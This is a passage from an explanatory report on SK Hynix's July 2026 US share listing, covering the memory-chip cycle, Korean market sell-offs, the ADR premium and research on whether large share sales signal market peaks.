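# SK Hynix's July 2026 US Listing and the Question of an AI Stock Market Peak

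## SK Hynix, memory chips and the rally before the listing

SK Hynix is a South Korean maker of memory chips, which store data in computers. On 10 July 2026 it began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in New York after selling $26.5 billion of new shares. *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale* (Gordon, 2026) ranked the sale behind only that of the rocket and AI company SpaceX a month earlier. Demand from AI data centers had pushed the share price up more than sevenfold in a year, and some investors saw such a large sale at that price as a sign that the boom in AI shares had peaked. A strategist at the French bank BNP Paribas responded the same day that markets looked more like 1998 than the dot-com peak of 2000.

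SK Hynix began in 1983 as Hyundai Electronics. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the Korean government pressed chipmakers to merge. Hyundai absorbed LG's semiconductor business and took on so much debt that creditors and the state had to bail the company out. Hyundai spun it off in 2003, and SK Group, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, bought it in 2012. By July 2026 its market value (the share price times the number of shares) had passed $1 trillion, which Samsung Electronics was the only other Korean company to have reached.

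### DRAM, NAND and high-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix sells two basic kinds of chip. Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a processor is currently using. It is fast, but its data fades unless the chip keeps refreshing it, and disappears when the power goes off. NAND flash memory is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it suits long-term storage in phones and solid-state drives. DRAM brought in 77.3% of the company's sales in the first quarter of 2026 and NAND 22.0%, according to SK Hynix's prospectus for the US sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026).

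High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM in which several chips are stacked and linked by vertical electrodes that run through microscopic holes in the silicon. The stack sits right beside the AI processor, and data can move through many short connections at once. Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, and it often limits how fast AI runs, because a large language model has to fetch enormous quantities of stored numbers for every piece of text it produces. If a processor could work through ten units of data a second but its memory delivers only four, the processor sits idle 60% of the time, and a faster processor would not help. Engineers call this bottleneck the memory wall.

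HBM is hard to make and expensive. In 2025 it cost more than five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix leads the HBM market, and its main rivals are Samsung and the American company Micron. The research firm IDC put SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 56.4% in the first quarter of 2026, while Euronext's *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut amid diminishing earnings optimism* gives an estimate of 58%. An AI server also needs NAND drives for storage and ordinary DRAM for its general-purpose processors, so an order for AI servers raises demand for all three products.

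### The memory cycle

Memory chips of the same type are close substitutes, factories take years to build, and most costs are fixed. Together, these conditions cause recurring swings in prices and profits, known as the memory cycle.

The rally began with a shortage of memory chips. In 2025 and 2026, chipmakers gave much of their limited factory space to HBM, which uses more silicon than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. That left less DRAM for PCs and phones just as data centers wanted more of it. Analysts at KB Securities, quoted by the Korean news publisher Herald Corp, estimated that suppliers were meeting only about half of customers' demand.

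Prices then rise, and profits rise much faster. The research firm Gartner, whose figures SK Hynix reproduced, forecast that ordinary DRAM would cost 198.1% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or almost three times as much. If a chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100, doubling the price to $200 triples the profit, from $50 to $150. Profits also fall faster than prices. A drop from $100 to $60 cuts the profit by four-fifths, from $50 to $10, and at $45 the maker loses $5 on every chip.

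High profits pay for new factories. SK Hynix started building the first plant of a new complex at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and expected to open its first production hall in early 2027. It was already bringing another plant, at Cheongju, into production. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said on the day of the listing that the company planned to double capacity within five years and that customers still wanted more. Competitors respond to the same prices with similar plans.

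Oversupply follows if the new plants open when demand has weakened. Customers can make it worse by ordering more than they need during a shortage, for fear of running out. When supply improves, they stop buying and use up their stocks. Prices drop, but the factories still have to run and research has to continue, so the makers cannot cut costs to match. The last such downturn came in the second half of 2022, after a strong 2021. By 2023 SK Hynix was selling chips for less than they cost to produce.

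The company's accounts, in trillions of won (a trillion won was worth about $650 million in June 2026), show how far it travelled from that low point:

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit | Spending on plant and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 | −1.6% | −9.1 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 66.2 | 48.1% | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 60.4% | 42.9 | 27.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 52.6 | 79.3% | 40.3 | 7.7 |

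Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. The last profit figure somewhat overstates the chip business's earnings, because about 14 trillion won of the quarter's pre-tax profit was net financial income. Even so, SK Hynix earned nearly as much in three months as in all of 2025.

SK Hynix told investors that the memory cycle should become milder because business customers with long-term AI plans are buying a growing share of the world's memory. Gartner put that share at 43.1% in 2025, up from 26.5% in 2020. But the same prospectus listed recurring oversupply first among the company's risks. Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner* includes a similar warning from Nick Einhorn of the research firm Renaissance Capital, who called memory "a very cyclical industry."

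### Where the money comes from

Most of the new demand traces back to a small group of buyers. AI companies such as OpenAI spend much of the money they get from customers and investors on renting computing power, largely from the biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. These include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also run their own AI services. The hyperscalers build data centers to supply the computing power. This spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure, or capex. Much of it goes on AI processors, mostly from Nvidia, which buys HBM from SK Hynix to put beside them. The servers also need DRAM and solid-state drives, which brings SK Hynix more orders.

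A cut in capex would therefore affect chipmakers quickly. SK Hynix usually agrees quantities and prices with customers at the time of purchase, and it warned that customers could reduce, delay or cancel orders. Its largest customer accounted for 23.9% of revenue in 2025. Production capacity cannot adjust as quickly because a factory takes two years to build.

By mid-2026 the hyperscalers were also spending more than their businesses brought in. Ma (2026) reported in *After a nearly 800% explosion, this AI stock's U.S. debut* that their spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027 and that they were issuing bonds and new shares to help pay for it. Memory orders had come to depend partly on lenders and shareholders continuing to fund the hyperscalers.

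### The rally

Ma reported that SK Hynix's shares had risen 770% in the twelve months to early July, even after falling 20% from their June peak. Micron's had risen 700%. Gordon, writing six days later, put SK Hynix's rise at more than 630%. Gains this large vary considerably with the dates chosen.

The effect on South Korea's stock market was unusually large. Its main index, KOSPI, weights companies by market value, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares of the index grew as their stocks rose. Together they made up a record 60% of it in late June, up from about 40% two years earlier, according to 张 in *高盛警告：三星+SK海力士权重再升1%，外资将撤出20亿美元*. The newspaper 서울신문, in *주가 올라도, 빠져도 "반도체 사라"… 낙수 효과 끊긴 증시* (2026), put the figure above 57% and found that little of the buying had spread to other industries. Nvidia and Apple, by comparison, together made up about 20% of the Nasdaq index. KOSPI had nearly doubled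 since January. Jun's *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom* (2026) reported that SK Hynix became the most valuable company on the exchange on 22 June, a position Samsung had held for 25 years.

Borrowed money made the swings larger. Small investors had bought the two shares on credit, and since May they had been able to buy funds that multiply the daily move of a single share. Such a fund has to buy more after a rise and sell after a fall, which pushes the price further in the same direction. According to Julius Baer, a Swiss bank whose figures 张 cited, a broad index of Korean shares had moved by more than 5% on a fifth of trading days in 2026, compared with 0.8% of trading days in 2025.

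### The first doubts

The first serious scare came in early June, when results from Broadcom, an American designer of AI chips, led investors to worry that chip profits had peaked. They were already uneasy about higher US interest rates and a weak won. *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (Jun, 2026) reports that KOSPI fell 5.5% on Friday 5 June and 8.3% the following Monday. Many analysts attributed the selling to profit-taking after a rise of more than 60% in two months. The index closed at a new record two weeks later, which seemed to support their view.

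The KOSPI fell 10% the next day, 23 June. SK Hynix and Samsung each lost more than 12%, together accounting for over seven of those ten points. Accounts of the cause differ. Ma blamed comments from SK Hynix that it would slow its AI memory business. *Korean article that sent memory stocks* (2026), a translation of the Korean press report behind the story, attributes the plan to industry sources. It says SK Hynix was only delaying the switch of some production lines to HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, because ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. This suggests a severe shortage of DRAM more than weak demand for AI, although investors who had bought the shares expecting rapid HBM growth could still be disappointed. Han Ji-young, an analyst at the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, blamed profit-taking by foreign investors, and noted in Jun (2026), *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics,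 SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, that oil prices, US bond yields and the dollar had hardly moved. Foreigners sold a net 5.79 trillion won of shares that day, while small Korean investors bought a record 11.11 trillion.

Strong results from Micron lifted the market for two days. On 26 June KOSPI dropped 5.8%, and the exchange halted trading for the second time that week and the fifth time that year. Jun (2026) noted in *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* that it had done so only eleven times in its history. The fall came just after Apple raised prices because of the cost of memory, an early hint that the shortage might put off buyers of ordinary devices.

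By early July the worry had spread from chip profits to funding. Bonds SpaceX issued after its share sale had fallen to prices typical of much riskier borrowers, and OpenAI was reportedly thinking of delaying its listing to 2027. On the day SK Hynix began trading in New York, *SK hynix's mega US listing set to revive chip rally* (Lee, 2026) described "mounting concerns" that the rally in chip shares had peaked.

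### Terms, and three separate questions

In a bubble, prices rise well beyond what later profits justify, because buyers expect further rises. For example, a share might rise from $100 to $400 while the company earns $5 a share. If earnings later settle at $20 a share, profits have caught up with the price, but if they settle at $6, most of the rise was a bubble.

The top is the highest closing price before a lasting fall. If a share closes at 80, 100 and then 90, the 100 may be the top, but a later close of 120 would prove it wasn't. Anyone who said on 8 June that KOSPI had reached its top was proved wrong within two weeks.

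A bear market is a fall of 20% or more from a peak. SK Hynix's Seoul shares had fallen that far by early July. The KOSPI closed on 10 July about 18% below its June record.

The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. A $100 share with an expected profit of $10 has a ratio of 10. If analysts cut the forecast to $2 and the price doesn't change, the ratio rises to 50. In a cyclical industry, a low ratio is therefore only as reliable as the profit forecast used to calculate it.

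American investors bought SK Hynix through American depositary receipts (ADRs), US-traded certificates that represent shares of a foreign company. Ten ADRs equal one Seoul share, so if a Seoul share is worth $1,500, an ADR that trades at $165 carries a 10% premium over the $150 of stock it represents.

The argument over the listing mixes the question of whether AI shares were in a bubble, which depends on the profits companies go on to earn, with the question of whether they had peaked, which depends on later prices. Shares can peak without a bubble, since an ordinary glut of memory chips could halve the share price of a soundly valued company. A bubble can also keep growing long after people have correctly identified it.

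The listing could have marked the top without causing it if the sale fell near the highest prices, perhaps because the company chose a good moment to sell. To cause the top, the sale had to push prices down, for instance by drawing money away from other chip shares. KOSPI's June record came eighteen days before trading began in New York, so if that was the top, the sale could have caused it only through investors' expectations. But Jun reported from that week that news of the planned listing had instead helped lift Korean shares in the two days before the fall of 26 June.

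## The share sale and its first weeks of trading

SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion by selling 177.9 million ADRs at $149 each on 9 July 2026, the day before they began trading. No foreign company had ever raised as much in a US share sale. The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) put the previous record, set by China's Alibaba, at $21.8 billion, and SpaceX's June sale at $75 billion. SK Hynix shares already traded in Seoul, so anyone could compare the two prices as soon as the ADRs began trading.

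### Terms of the sale

The ADRs represent 17.79 million newly issued shares, according to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), the final version of the document that US law requires for such a sale. The Korea Times, carrying a story from the news agency Yonhap, incorrectly gave 22.5 million. Ten ADRs equal one share. At the resulting price of $1,490 a share, 22.5 million shares would have raised $33.5 billion, more than the sale did.

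Korean law partly determined that number. SK Square, the SK Group holding company that is SK Hynix's largest shareholder, must keep at least 20% of SK Hynix's issued shares, and its percentage falls whenever SK Hynix issues new shares to others. The board took this rule into account on 24 June when it set a maximum of 17.79 million new shares, about 2.5% of those already issued, and SK Hynix sold them all. The sale raised so many dollars mainly because the share price was high. At the Seoul share's lowest close of 2025, 164,800 won, the same number of shares would have raised about 2.9 trillion won instead of 40 trillion.

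Because the company fixed the number of shares before the price, the amount it could expect to raise depended on its share price. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported an initial maximum of 45.45 trillion won, or about 2.55 million won a share. In its preliminary filing, SK Hynix calculated that the Seoul price on 3 July was equivalent to $158.14 per ADR. By 9 July the Seoul share price had fallen to 2,186,000 won. The $149 issue price was about 3% higher than that, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *TSMC 사례처럼…하이닉스 ADR, '역김치 프리미엄' 형성되나* (2026).

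Demand was still strong. Xinhua's *S. Korea's memory chipmaker makes debut on Nasdaq, riding U.S. AI frenzy* (2026) cites market sources who said the sale was more than seven times oversubscribed, which would mean orders of at least $185 billion. That probably overstates what investors wanted, because those who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they need. Before the pricing, Baillie Gifford (a Scottish fund manager), Coatue (a US investment firm) and Situational Awareness Partners (a fund that invests in AI) had indicated that they might buy up to $7 billion between them, over a quarter of the total. None had made a binding commitment.

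The sale diluted existing shareholders only slightly. Someone who owned 1% of the outstanding shares beforehand owned about 0.976% afterwards. The sale also raised the company's net tangible assets (everything it owns except intangibles and deferred tax, minus its debts) from $14.69 to $17.94 per ADR. New investors paid $149 per ADR, mostly for profits they expected SK Hynix to earn later. The banks that arranged the sale kept about $258 million, or 1% of the proceeds.

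### What the money was for

SK Hynix listed three uses for the proceeds. It was building a first chip plant at Yongin and a packaging plant at Cheongju, where it will stack and seal finished chips. It was also buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The costs still to come, in trillions of won, were as follows:

| Project | Remaining cost | Due by end of 2027 |
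|---|---|---|
| First plant at Yongin (without its equipment) | 26.6 | 17.5 |
| Packaging plant at Cheongju | 18.9 | 2.6 |
| EUV scanners | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Total | 57.4 | 32.0 |

The sale raised about 40 trillion won after fees, enough to cover roughly 70% of the total. The company planned to pay the rest from its own cash flow and borrowing. It told investors that it might change the plans if the memory market changed, and that it would keep wide discretion over how to spend the money.

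SK Hynix could have paid for all this without selling shares, at least while the boom lasted. In the first quarter of 2026, its operations generated 26.3 trillion won in cash, and it spent 7.7 trillion on plant and equipment. At the end of March it held about 54 trillion won in cash and short-term investments and owed lenders about 19 trillion. Herald Corp reported in June that net cash of 100 trillion won was within reach.

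The best argument for raising money anyway is that memory profits are cyclical. The building programme runs to 2030, and SK Hynix cannot count on profits staying at their first-quarter level for that long. In 2023 its operations brought in only 4.3 trillion won, while it spent 8.3 trillion on plant and equipment. A chipmaker that raises cash near the top of a cycle can keep building through the next downturn, when shares fetch far less and lenders are more cautious. That is prudent for the company but less reassuring for people buying the shares, which is why some investors read the sale as a warning.

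### American investors and the gap with Micron

SK Hynix also wanted American shareholders. The United States accounted for 68.8% of its revenue in 2025, but few Americans could easily buy the stock. Fortune (2026) reported that before the listing, investors could buy the Seoul shares outside US trading hours or buy unsponsored ADRs, which banks create without the company's involvement. These ADRs traded so rarely that they were hard to buy or sell, and they had performed worse than the Seoul shares.

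Kang (2026) reported in *SK hynix lists ADRs on Nasdaq to expand global AI presence* that SK Hynix hoped the listing would help it widen its investor base, find partners for new kinds of computing and become a "core AI partner" to its customers.

Many analysts thought the real attraction was a higher valuation. SK Hynix traded at about 6.8 times forward earnings and Micron at about 13, according to the data company LSEG. At Micron's ratio, SK Hynix's share price would have almost doubled. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst at Morningstar, saw the sale mainly as a way to narrow this gap, since investors have long valued Korean memory makers below American ones.

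However, a company that thinks its shares are cheap normally avoids selling them. At 6.8 times earnings, SK Hynix gave up a claim on about $14.70 of expected annual profit for every $100 it raised, far more than the annual interest on a loan of that size. The sale makes sense if the listing raises the price of all the other shares. SK Hynix was worth about $1 trillion, so a 10% rise would have added $100 billion to its value, nearly four times what the sale raised.

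The sale also makes sense if the managers doubted that profits would stay so high. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the New York investment firm Great Hill Capital, took roughly this view of the company and its bankers. "They're seeing excessive valuations, and they want to take advantage of it," he told Xinhua. The prospectus does not establish which consideration mattered more, and both may have played a part.

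### The ADR premium

SK Hynix's Seoul shares closed at 2.18 million won on 10 July, or roughly $1,445 at about 1,509 won to the dollar. Each ADR represents a tenth of a share, so the equivalent price was about $144.50. The ADR ended its first day at $168.01, a premium of about 16% over the Seoul price.

The two closing prices were more than thirteen hours apart, and news can arrive in between, so part of any day's premium may reflect how traders expect the shares to move in Seoul the next morning. Even if none of a 16% premium came from such expectations, it would raise the price from 6.8 times forward earnings to only about 7.9, far below Micron's 13.

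A gap like this normally attracts arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. At 10 July prices, a trader would buy one Seoul share for $1,445, exchange it for ten ADRs and sell them for $1,680, making $235 before costs. As more traders did this, their buying would raise the Seoul price and their selling would lower the ADR price until little profit remained.

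Nobody could make the exchange in July because Citibank, which issues the ADRs and holds the shares behind them, had closed its books until the new shares were listed in Seoul on 29 July. A cap on the number of ADRs was a more lasting obstacle. In *美股溢价飞天！海力士的“美股-韩股”套利交易最早要到7月29日，且散户无法参与*, 赵 relayed an example from the Korea Securities Depository, which keeps the country's share records. If a company allows ADRs on a million shares and 900,000 already back ADRs, investors can convert only another 100,000.

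No more SK Hynix shares could be converted into ADRs, because the July sale had used up the cap of 2.5% of the company's shares. The depository's chief executive, Rhee Yunsu, confirmed this on 23 July, according to 赵's *转换额度耗尽！SK海力士ADR套利窗口关闭，此前价差一度高达51%*. Further conversions would be possible only after holders converted ADRs back into Seoul shares, which they could do without a cap.

These rules limit how far the ADR price can fall below the Seoul share price, but not how far it can rise above it. If ADRs became cheaper than Seoul shares, traders could buy them, convert them and sell the shares in Seoul at a profit. When ADRs are more expensive, the only conversion open to traders, from ADRs into Seoul shares, loses money, so nobody makes it and no room opens under the cap.

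Small investors faced a further barrier because their trading apps did not offer the conversion. Reports differed on whether other investors needed a separate filing to turn Seoul shares into ADRs. *SK하이닉스 ADR 30일부터 전환…차익거래는 '제한적'* (서, 2026) reported that they did, whereas 파이낸셜뉴스 had reported that they did not as long as the total stayed within the number already issued. The difference had little practical effect because the cap was full.

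Professional investors could still bet on the gap closing, without converting anything, by buying Seoul shares and selling borrowed ADRs. But no rule forced the prices together by any particular date, and waiting could be expensive. Someone who placed this bet at the closing prices of 10 July would have lost about $420 per Seoul share within two trading days, as the premium rose from 16% to 51%.

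Shortly before the listing, the Swiss bank UBS advised clients to make the opposite bet by buying the ADRs and selling borrowed Seoul shares. This trade pushes the two prices further apart when enough people make it.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has a similar one-way arrangement, and its history suggests that a premium can last for years. Lee (2026), in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*, cited Kim Soo-hyun of the Korean broker DS Investment & Securities, who put TSMC's premium at 24% to 26% early in the AI rally and 14% some years later. It shrank mostly because the shares in Taiwan caught up. Kim expected SK Hynix's premium to be limited too, since global investors can buy the cheaper Seoul shares instead. Buying those shares narrows the gap, but much more slowly than conversion would.

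SK Hynix, which sets the maximum number of ADRs, could speed this up by allowing more. If investors exchanged existing shares for ADRs, the total number of shares would stay the same and SK Square would keep its 20% stake. Kim Min-gyu, an analyst at KB Securities, thought the company had ample room to issue more. But a larger supply would probably lower the ADR price, so the company had little reason to hurry.

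### Index funds, leveraged funds and Korean buyers

Admission to the US chip index could instead raise the premium if the supply of ADRs stayed fixed, because funds that track the index have to buy every company in it, whatever the price. But Kim Min-gyu did not expect SK Hynix to join the index before September 2027, so index funds' purchases can explain July's prices only to the extent that investors were already buying in anticipation of them.

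Leveraged funds had a more immediate effect. US funds tied to the ADR, which work like the Korean ones, were due to start trading in the week of 13 July. Suppose such a fund offers double the ADR's daily return and holds $100 million of investors' money, so it has $200 million of exposure to the ADR. If the ADR rises 10%, the fund gains $20 million, which leaves it with $120 million of investors' money and $220 million of exposure. It needs $240 million of exposure to double the next day's return, so it buys another $20 million. After a 10% fall, it would have to sell $20 million.

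US exchanges set no daily limit on how far such trades can push a price. When the ADR is rising faster than the Seoul share, the extra buying widens the gap between their prices. Later selling can narrow it just as quickly, and the trades do not by themselves create a lasting premium.

Lee (2026), in *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home*, reported that Korean investors had bought a net $675.5 million of the ADRs by 27 July. They paid more than they would have for the shares at home and became liable for a 22% tax on gains above a small allowance, whereas most small investors pay no tax on gains from Korean shares. Some said on internet forums that the ADRs appealed because they fell less, rebounded more and traded at night. Owen Lamont, a senior vice president at the US firm Acadian Asset Management, could understand why a foreigner might buy them but called the Korean purchases "nonsensical".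 The purchases equalled about 2.5% of the ADRs' total value at the issue price, so they can account for only part of the premium.

### The first day and the fall in Seoul

The ADRs opened at $170 on Friday 10 July and closed at $168.01, 12.8% above the issue price, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix rises nearly 13% in debut on Wall Street* (2026). The Seoul share had slipped 0.3% earlier that day. The listing clearly caused the ADRs' gain, which reflected a shortage of ADRs more than any news about memory chips. The company had set the issue price close to the Seoul price, many investors had received fewer ADRs than they ordered, and no one could create more by converting Seoul shares.

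SK Hynix fell 15.37% to 1,845,000 won when the Seoul market reopened on Monday 13 July. It was the company's largest percentage fall ever (김, 2026, *코스피 ‘검은 월요일’… 7000도 무너졌다*). Samsung lost 10.7%, and the KOSPI dropped 8.95% to 6,806.93. The exchange halted trading for the seventh time that year.

Analysts offered several reasons, some directly connected to the listing. In *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (Lee, 2026), Kim Seok-hwan of the Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities said investors took profits because the event they had been waiting for was over. UBS's advice to bet against the Seoul shares added to the selling pressure. Some foreign investors may also have sold in Seoul because they could now own the company in New York, but none of the July reports measured how many did.

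Other reasons concerned earnings. The broker Korea Investment & Securities warned that day that SK Hynix's second-quarter profit could fall short of expectations. In AsiaOne's *SK Hynix sinks after Nasdaq debut amid profit-taking, easing earnings optimism* (2026), Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, said HBM4 shipments did not seem to have grown significantly, although investors had expected them to grow from the second quarter. He added that SK Hynix was gaining less than Samsung from higher prices for ordinary DRAM because more of its business was in HBM.

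Tension between the United States and Iran had also risen over the weekend. Borrowed money made the fall worse. Brokers had sold 142 billion won of shares on 9 July to recover loans from customers whose holdings had lost value, up from 29 billion the day before. Such sales usually lag the losses that trigger them, so more were likely on Monday. *코스피, 두 달 만에 7000선 내줬다…SK하이닉스 12% 폭락* (송, 2026) also mentioned fears that leveraged products would add to the selling.

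Samsung's fall gives a rough way to separate these causes. Samsung had not listed in New York, and investors had no reason to sell its shares over slow HBM4 shipments at SK Hynix, yet they fell 10.7%. About 10.7 percentage points of SK Hynix's fall therefore probably came from causes that affected both companies, such as forced selling, Iran and general worry about memory profits. That leaves nearly five percentage points for causes specific to SK Hynix, including the listing, the UBS trade and the earnings warning.

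The estimate is crude because disappointment over the listing could have spread to Samsung through funds and borrowers that held both stocks. If it did, the five points understate the damage from the sale. Even so, the listing is unlikely to account for most of the 9% fall in the whole index. There was also little sign of weaker sales. Korean chip exports in the first ten days of July were 193% higher than a year earlier, though higher prices explain some of the increase.

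### From $194 to below the issue price

The ADR fell about 9% in New York on Monday, after the Seoul share had fallen 15.4%. Mo Aziz, an independent analyst who publishes on the research platform Smartkarma, argued that the gap reflected the obstacles to arbitrage rather than different American and Korean views of the company. Tuesday's trading supported his argument, as the Seoul share recovered by roughly 4% while the ADR rose 27.3% to $193.92.

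No news about SK Hynix's business could justify such different moves in the same company's shares on the same day. US exchanges had just begun trading options on the ADR, and 赵 reported that buyers concentrated on short-dated calls, which give the holder the right to buy at a fixed price for a short time. Dealers who sell calls usually buy some of the underlying shares to protect themselves. Because the number of ADRs was fixed and Citibank's books were closed, that extra demand raised the price directly. The listing therefore caused Tuesday's jump in the sense that it created a scarce security and new ways to bet on it.

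The premium changed as follows. Amounts marked "about" come from reported percentage changes:

| Time in July | Seoul share, won | ADR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing on the 9th | 2,186,000 | $149.00 | about 3% |
| New York close on the 10th | 2,180,000 | $168.01 | 16% |
| Seoul close on the 13th | 1,845,000 | $168.01 (previous close) | 37% |
| New York close on the 13th | 1,845,000 | about $152 | about 24% |
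| New York close on the 14th | about 1.91 million | $193.92 | 51% |
| New York close on the 27th | 1.7 to 1.8 million | $143.02 | about 17% to 23% |

The ADR's gains lasted only a few days. On Thursday 16 July the KOSPI fell 6.37%, one day after a sharp rebound. In *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout*, Lee (2026) attributed the fall to fears that spending on AI data centers was slowing and that competition in memory chips was growing. Neither fear had much to do with the New York share sale. On Friday the ADR traded below $149 for the first time, at least 23% below Tuesday's close. It could fall further than the Seoul share because so much of its price had been a premium over that share.

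The stock recovered enough to stay above the issue price at the close until 27 July, when it closed at $143.02. That was 4% below the issue price, 16% below the opening price of $170 and 26% below Tuesday's close.

The premium had hidden how much the underlying shares had lost. The Seoul stock underlying each ADR was worth less than $149 on the first day of trading and only about $116 to $123 by 27 July. If the premium had disappeared that day, investors who bought in the sale would have been down around a fifth. Large daily swings had also become normal. Lee reported that annualized volatility since the listing had passed 100% for the Seoul share and 200% for the ADR, which corresponds to typical daily moves of about 6% and 13%.

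### The last days of July

The heaviest fall in the Korean market came on Tuesday 28 July, when the KOSPI lost 10.84% and closed at 6,023.63. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026) linked the fall to a worldwide sell-off in chip shares and to growing competition from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM. More Chinese supply would threaten the high prices behind Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits. The listing was more than two weeks old by then, and it is not a good explanation for a fall that began with chip shares around the world.

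SK Hynix shares fell a further 13%, nearly, during trading on 29 July, after the company's earnings call. The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026) reported that profit had risen sixfold and that the company was increasing its capital spending, but that it had not reassured investors about how much money it would return to them. The KOSPI fell as much as 8.2% that day, dropping below 6,000 for the first time since April.

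The complaint about returns had some basis. SK Hynix paid about 2.1 trillion won in dividends for 2025, roughly 5% of its net profit. Its policy for 2025 to 2027 promised a regular dividend of only 1,500 won a year per share, and a share cost more than two million won in early July. The company then raised another 40 trillion won from new shareholders. The sale may have made investors less patient with its plans for the cash, but the shares fell after the earnings call and during a wider sell-off.

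The new shares also joined the Seoul exchange on 29 July, but they stayed with Citibank's custodian as backing for the ADRs, so the listing did not itself add to the shares for sale in a falling market. Investors could begin converting ADRs into Seoul shares only on 30 July, and as long as the ADRs remained more expensive, anyone who converted them to sell in Seoul would have lost money.

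## The argument that the sale marked the top

On the day of the listing, Roth Capital, a US investment bank, asked its clients whether such a large share sale after such a steep rise marked the top. Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital thought valuations were excessive and called the trade crowded. In a crowded trade, most of the investors who might want a share already own it, which leaves few new buyers and many potential sellers. UBS's index of market fragility was at a record.

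Crowding and fragility affect how far prices may fall once something goes wrong, but investors can't use them to predict when that will happen. KOSPI, for example, set a new record only two weeks after its plunge in early June. An investor who treats this sale as the top needs a reason to think that large share sales happen at peaks.

### Informed sellers

One reason is that managers know more than investors about their company's orders, prices and costs. If they think the shares are worth less than the market price, they can help existing shareholders by selling new ones. For example, if SK Hynix's managers correctly thought an ADR was worth $120, selling 177.9 million of them at $149 would have gained the company about $5.2 billion at the buyers' expense. Investors who understand this should treat a share sale as bad news.

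The incentive was fairly weak in this case, since $5.2 billion is about 0.5% of a company worth $1 trillion. The size of the sale is a poor guide to what managers believed. Managers sure of a collapse would have wanted to sell much more than 2.5% of the company, but the rule protecting SK Square's stake limited the sale.

SK Hynix's plan to double its capacity in five years suggests that its managers were optimistic about demand. But memory makers have often expanded just before a glut, so that optimism may have been sincere but mistaken. The managers also know far more about memory prices than about the value of cloud or software companies, so even a well-informed decision to sell would be better evidence of a peak in memory shares than in AI shares generally.

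### Money absorbed by new shares

LRG Wealth Advisors' *A Review of History's Largest Initial Public Offerings*, written before SpaceX's sale, gives another reason. A giant offering absorbs a great deal of money and can succeed only when investors are unusually eager to buy. When a company sells new shares, it may spend the cash on a factory, leaving investors as a group with more shares and less cash. Cash paid for existing shares goes to another investor, who can buy something else with it. A fund with no spare cash would have to sell other shares, perhaps Micron's, to buy SK Hynix.

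This probably happened to some extent, but the $26.5 billion sale equalled less than 0.05% of the value of US shares, which were worth more than $60 trillion in 2026. *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (Baker and Wurgler, 2000) reports that American companies' new shares equalled 1.7% of the market's value in an average year between 1927 and 1996, and 11.6% in 1929.

The sale was also seven times oversubscribed, so even if investors had inflated their orders, it left many would-be buyers with money to spend. The absorption argument is stronger for specialist chip funds, which have less money and fewer other shares to sell, but there are no figures on how much those funds sold to pay for their ADRs.

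### How companies' shares perform after a sale

Economists have studied whether companies disappoint investors after selling shares. They distinguish initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, from seasoned offerings by companies whose shares already trade publicly. SK Hynix's sale was a seasoned offering, although many reports called it an IPO.

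Loughran and Ritter (1995), in *The New Issues Puzzle*, studied companies that sold shares between 1970 and 1990. Over the five years after the sale, investors earned an average of 5% a year on IPOs and 7% a year on seasoned offerings. They would have needed to invest 44% more in these companies than in companies of the same size that hadn't sold shares to have the same wealth after five years.

These returns are poor but positive. At 7% a year, an ADR bought for $149 would be worth about $209 after five years. The result is a reason to be cautious about buying newly issued shares, but a much weaker reason to expect a crash.

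Even the poor returns are open to dispute. Ritter (2003), in a survey of the research, called long-run underperformance "contentious". Eckbo, Masulis and Norli (2000), in *Seasoned public offerings*, examined more than 7,000 seasoned share and debt issues and attributed the low returns to lower risk. Selling shares reduces a company's debt relative to its equity, which makes its shares less exposed to default and unexpected inflation. On this account, investors did not overpay for the shares but accepted a lower average return because the shares were safer.

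That explanation doesn't fit SK Hynix well. The company already had far more cash than debt, and the sale increased its share count by only 2.5%, so it can hardly have made the stock much safer.

Huang and Ritter (2018) found that repeated share sales are a worse sign than a single one. Companies that had sold shares three times in three years underperformed companies that had sold none by 1.25% a month, or about 14% over a year, after adjusting for several differences between them. The repeat sellers' shares also did worse when they announced earnings, which is easier to explain by investors having expected too much than by lower risk. By this standard, SK Hynix's sale was a mild warning, and further sales in the next year or two would be a stronger one.

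### Share sales and the whole market

A company's shares can do badly while the market rises. Baker and Wurgler therefore studied whether American companies as a group favour shares over debt just before the market does badly. For each year from 1927 to 1996, they calculated what they called the equity share:

equity share = shares sold ÷ (shares sold + debt sold)

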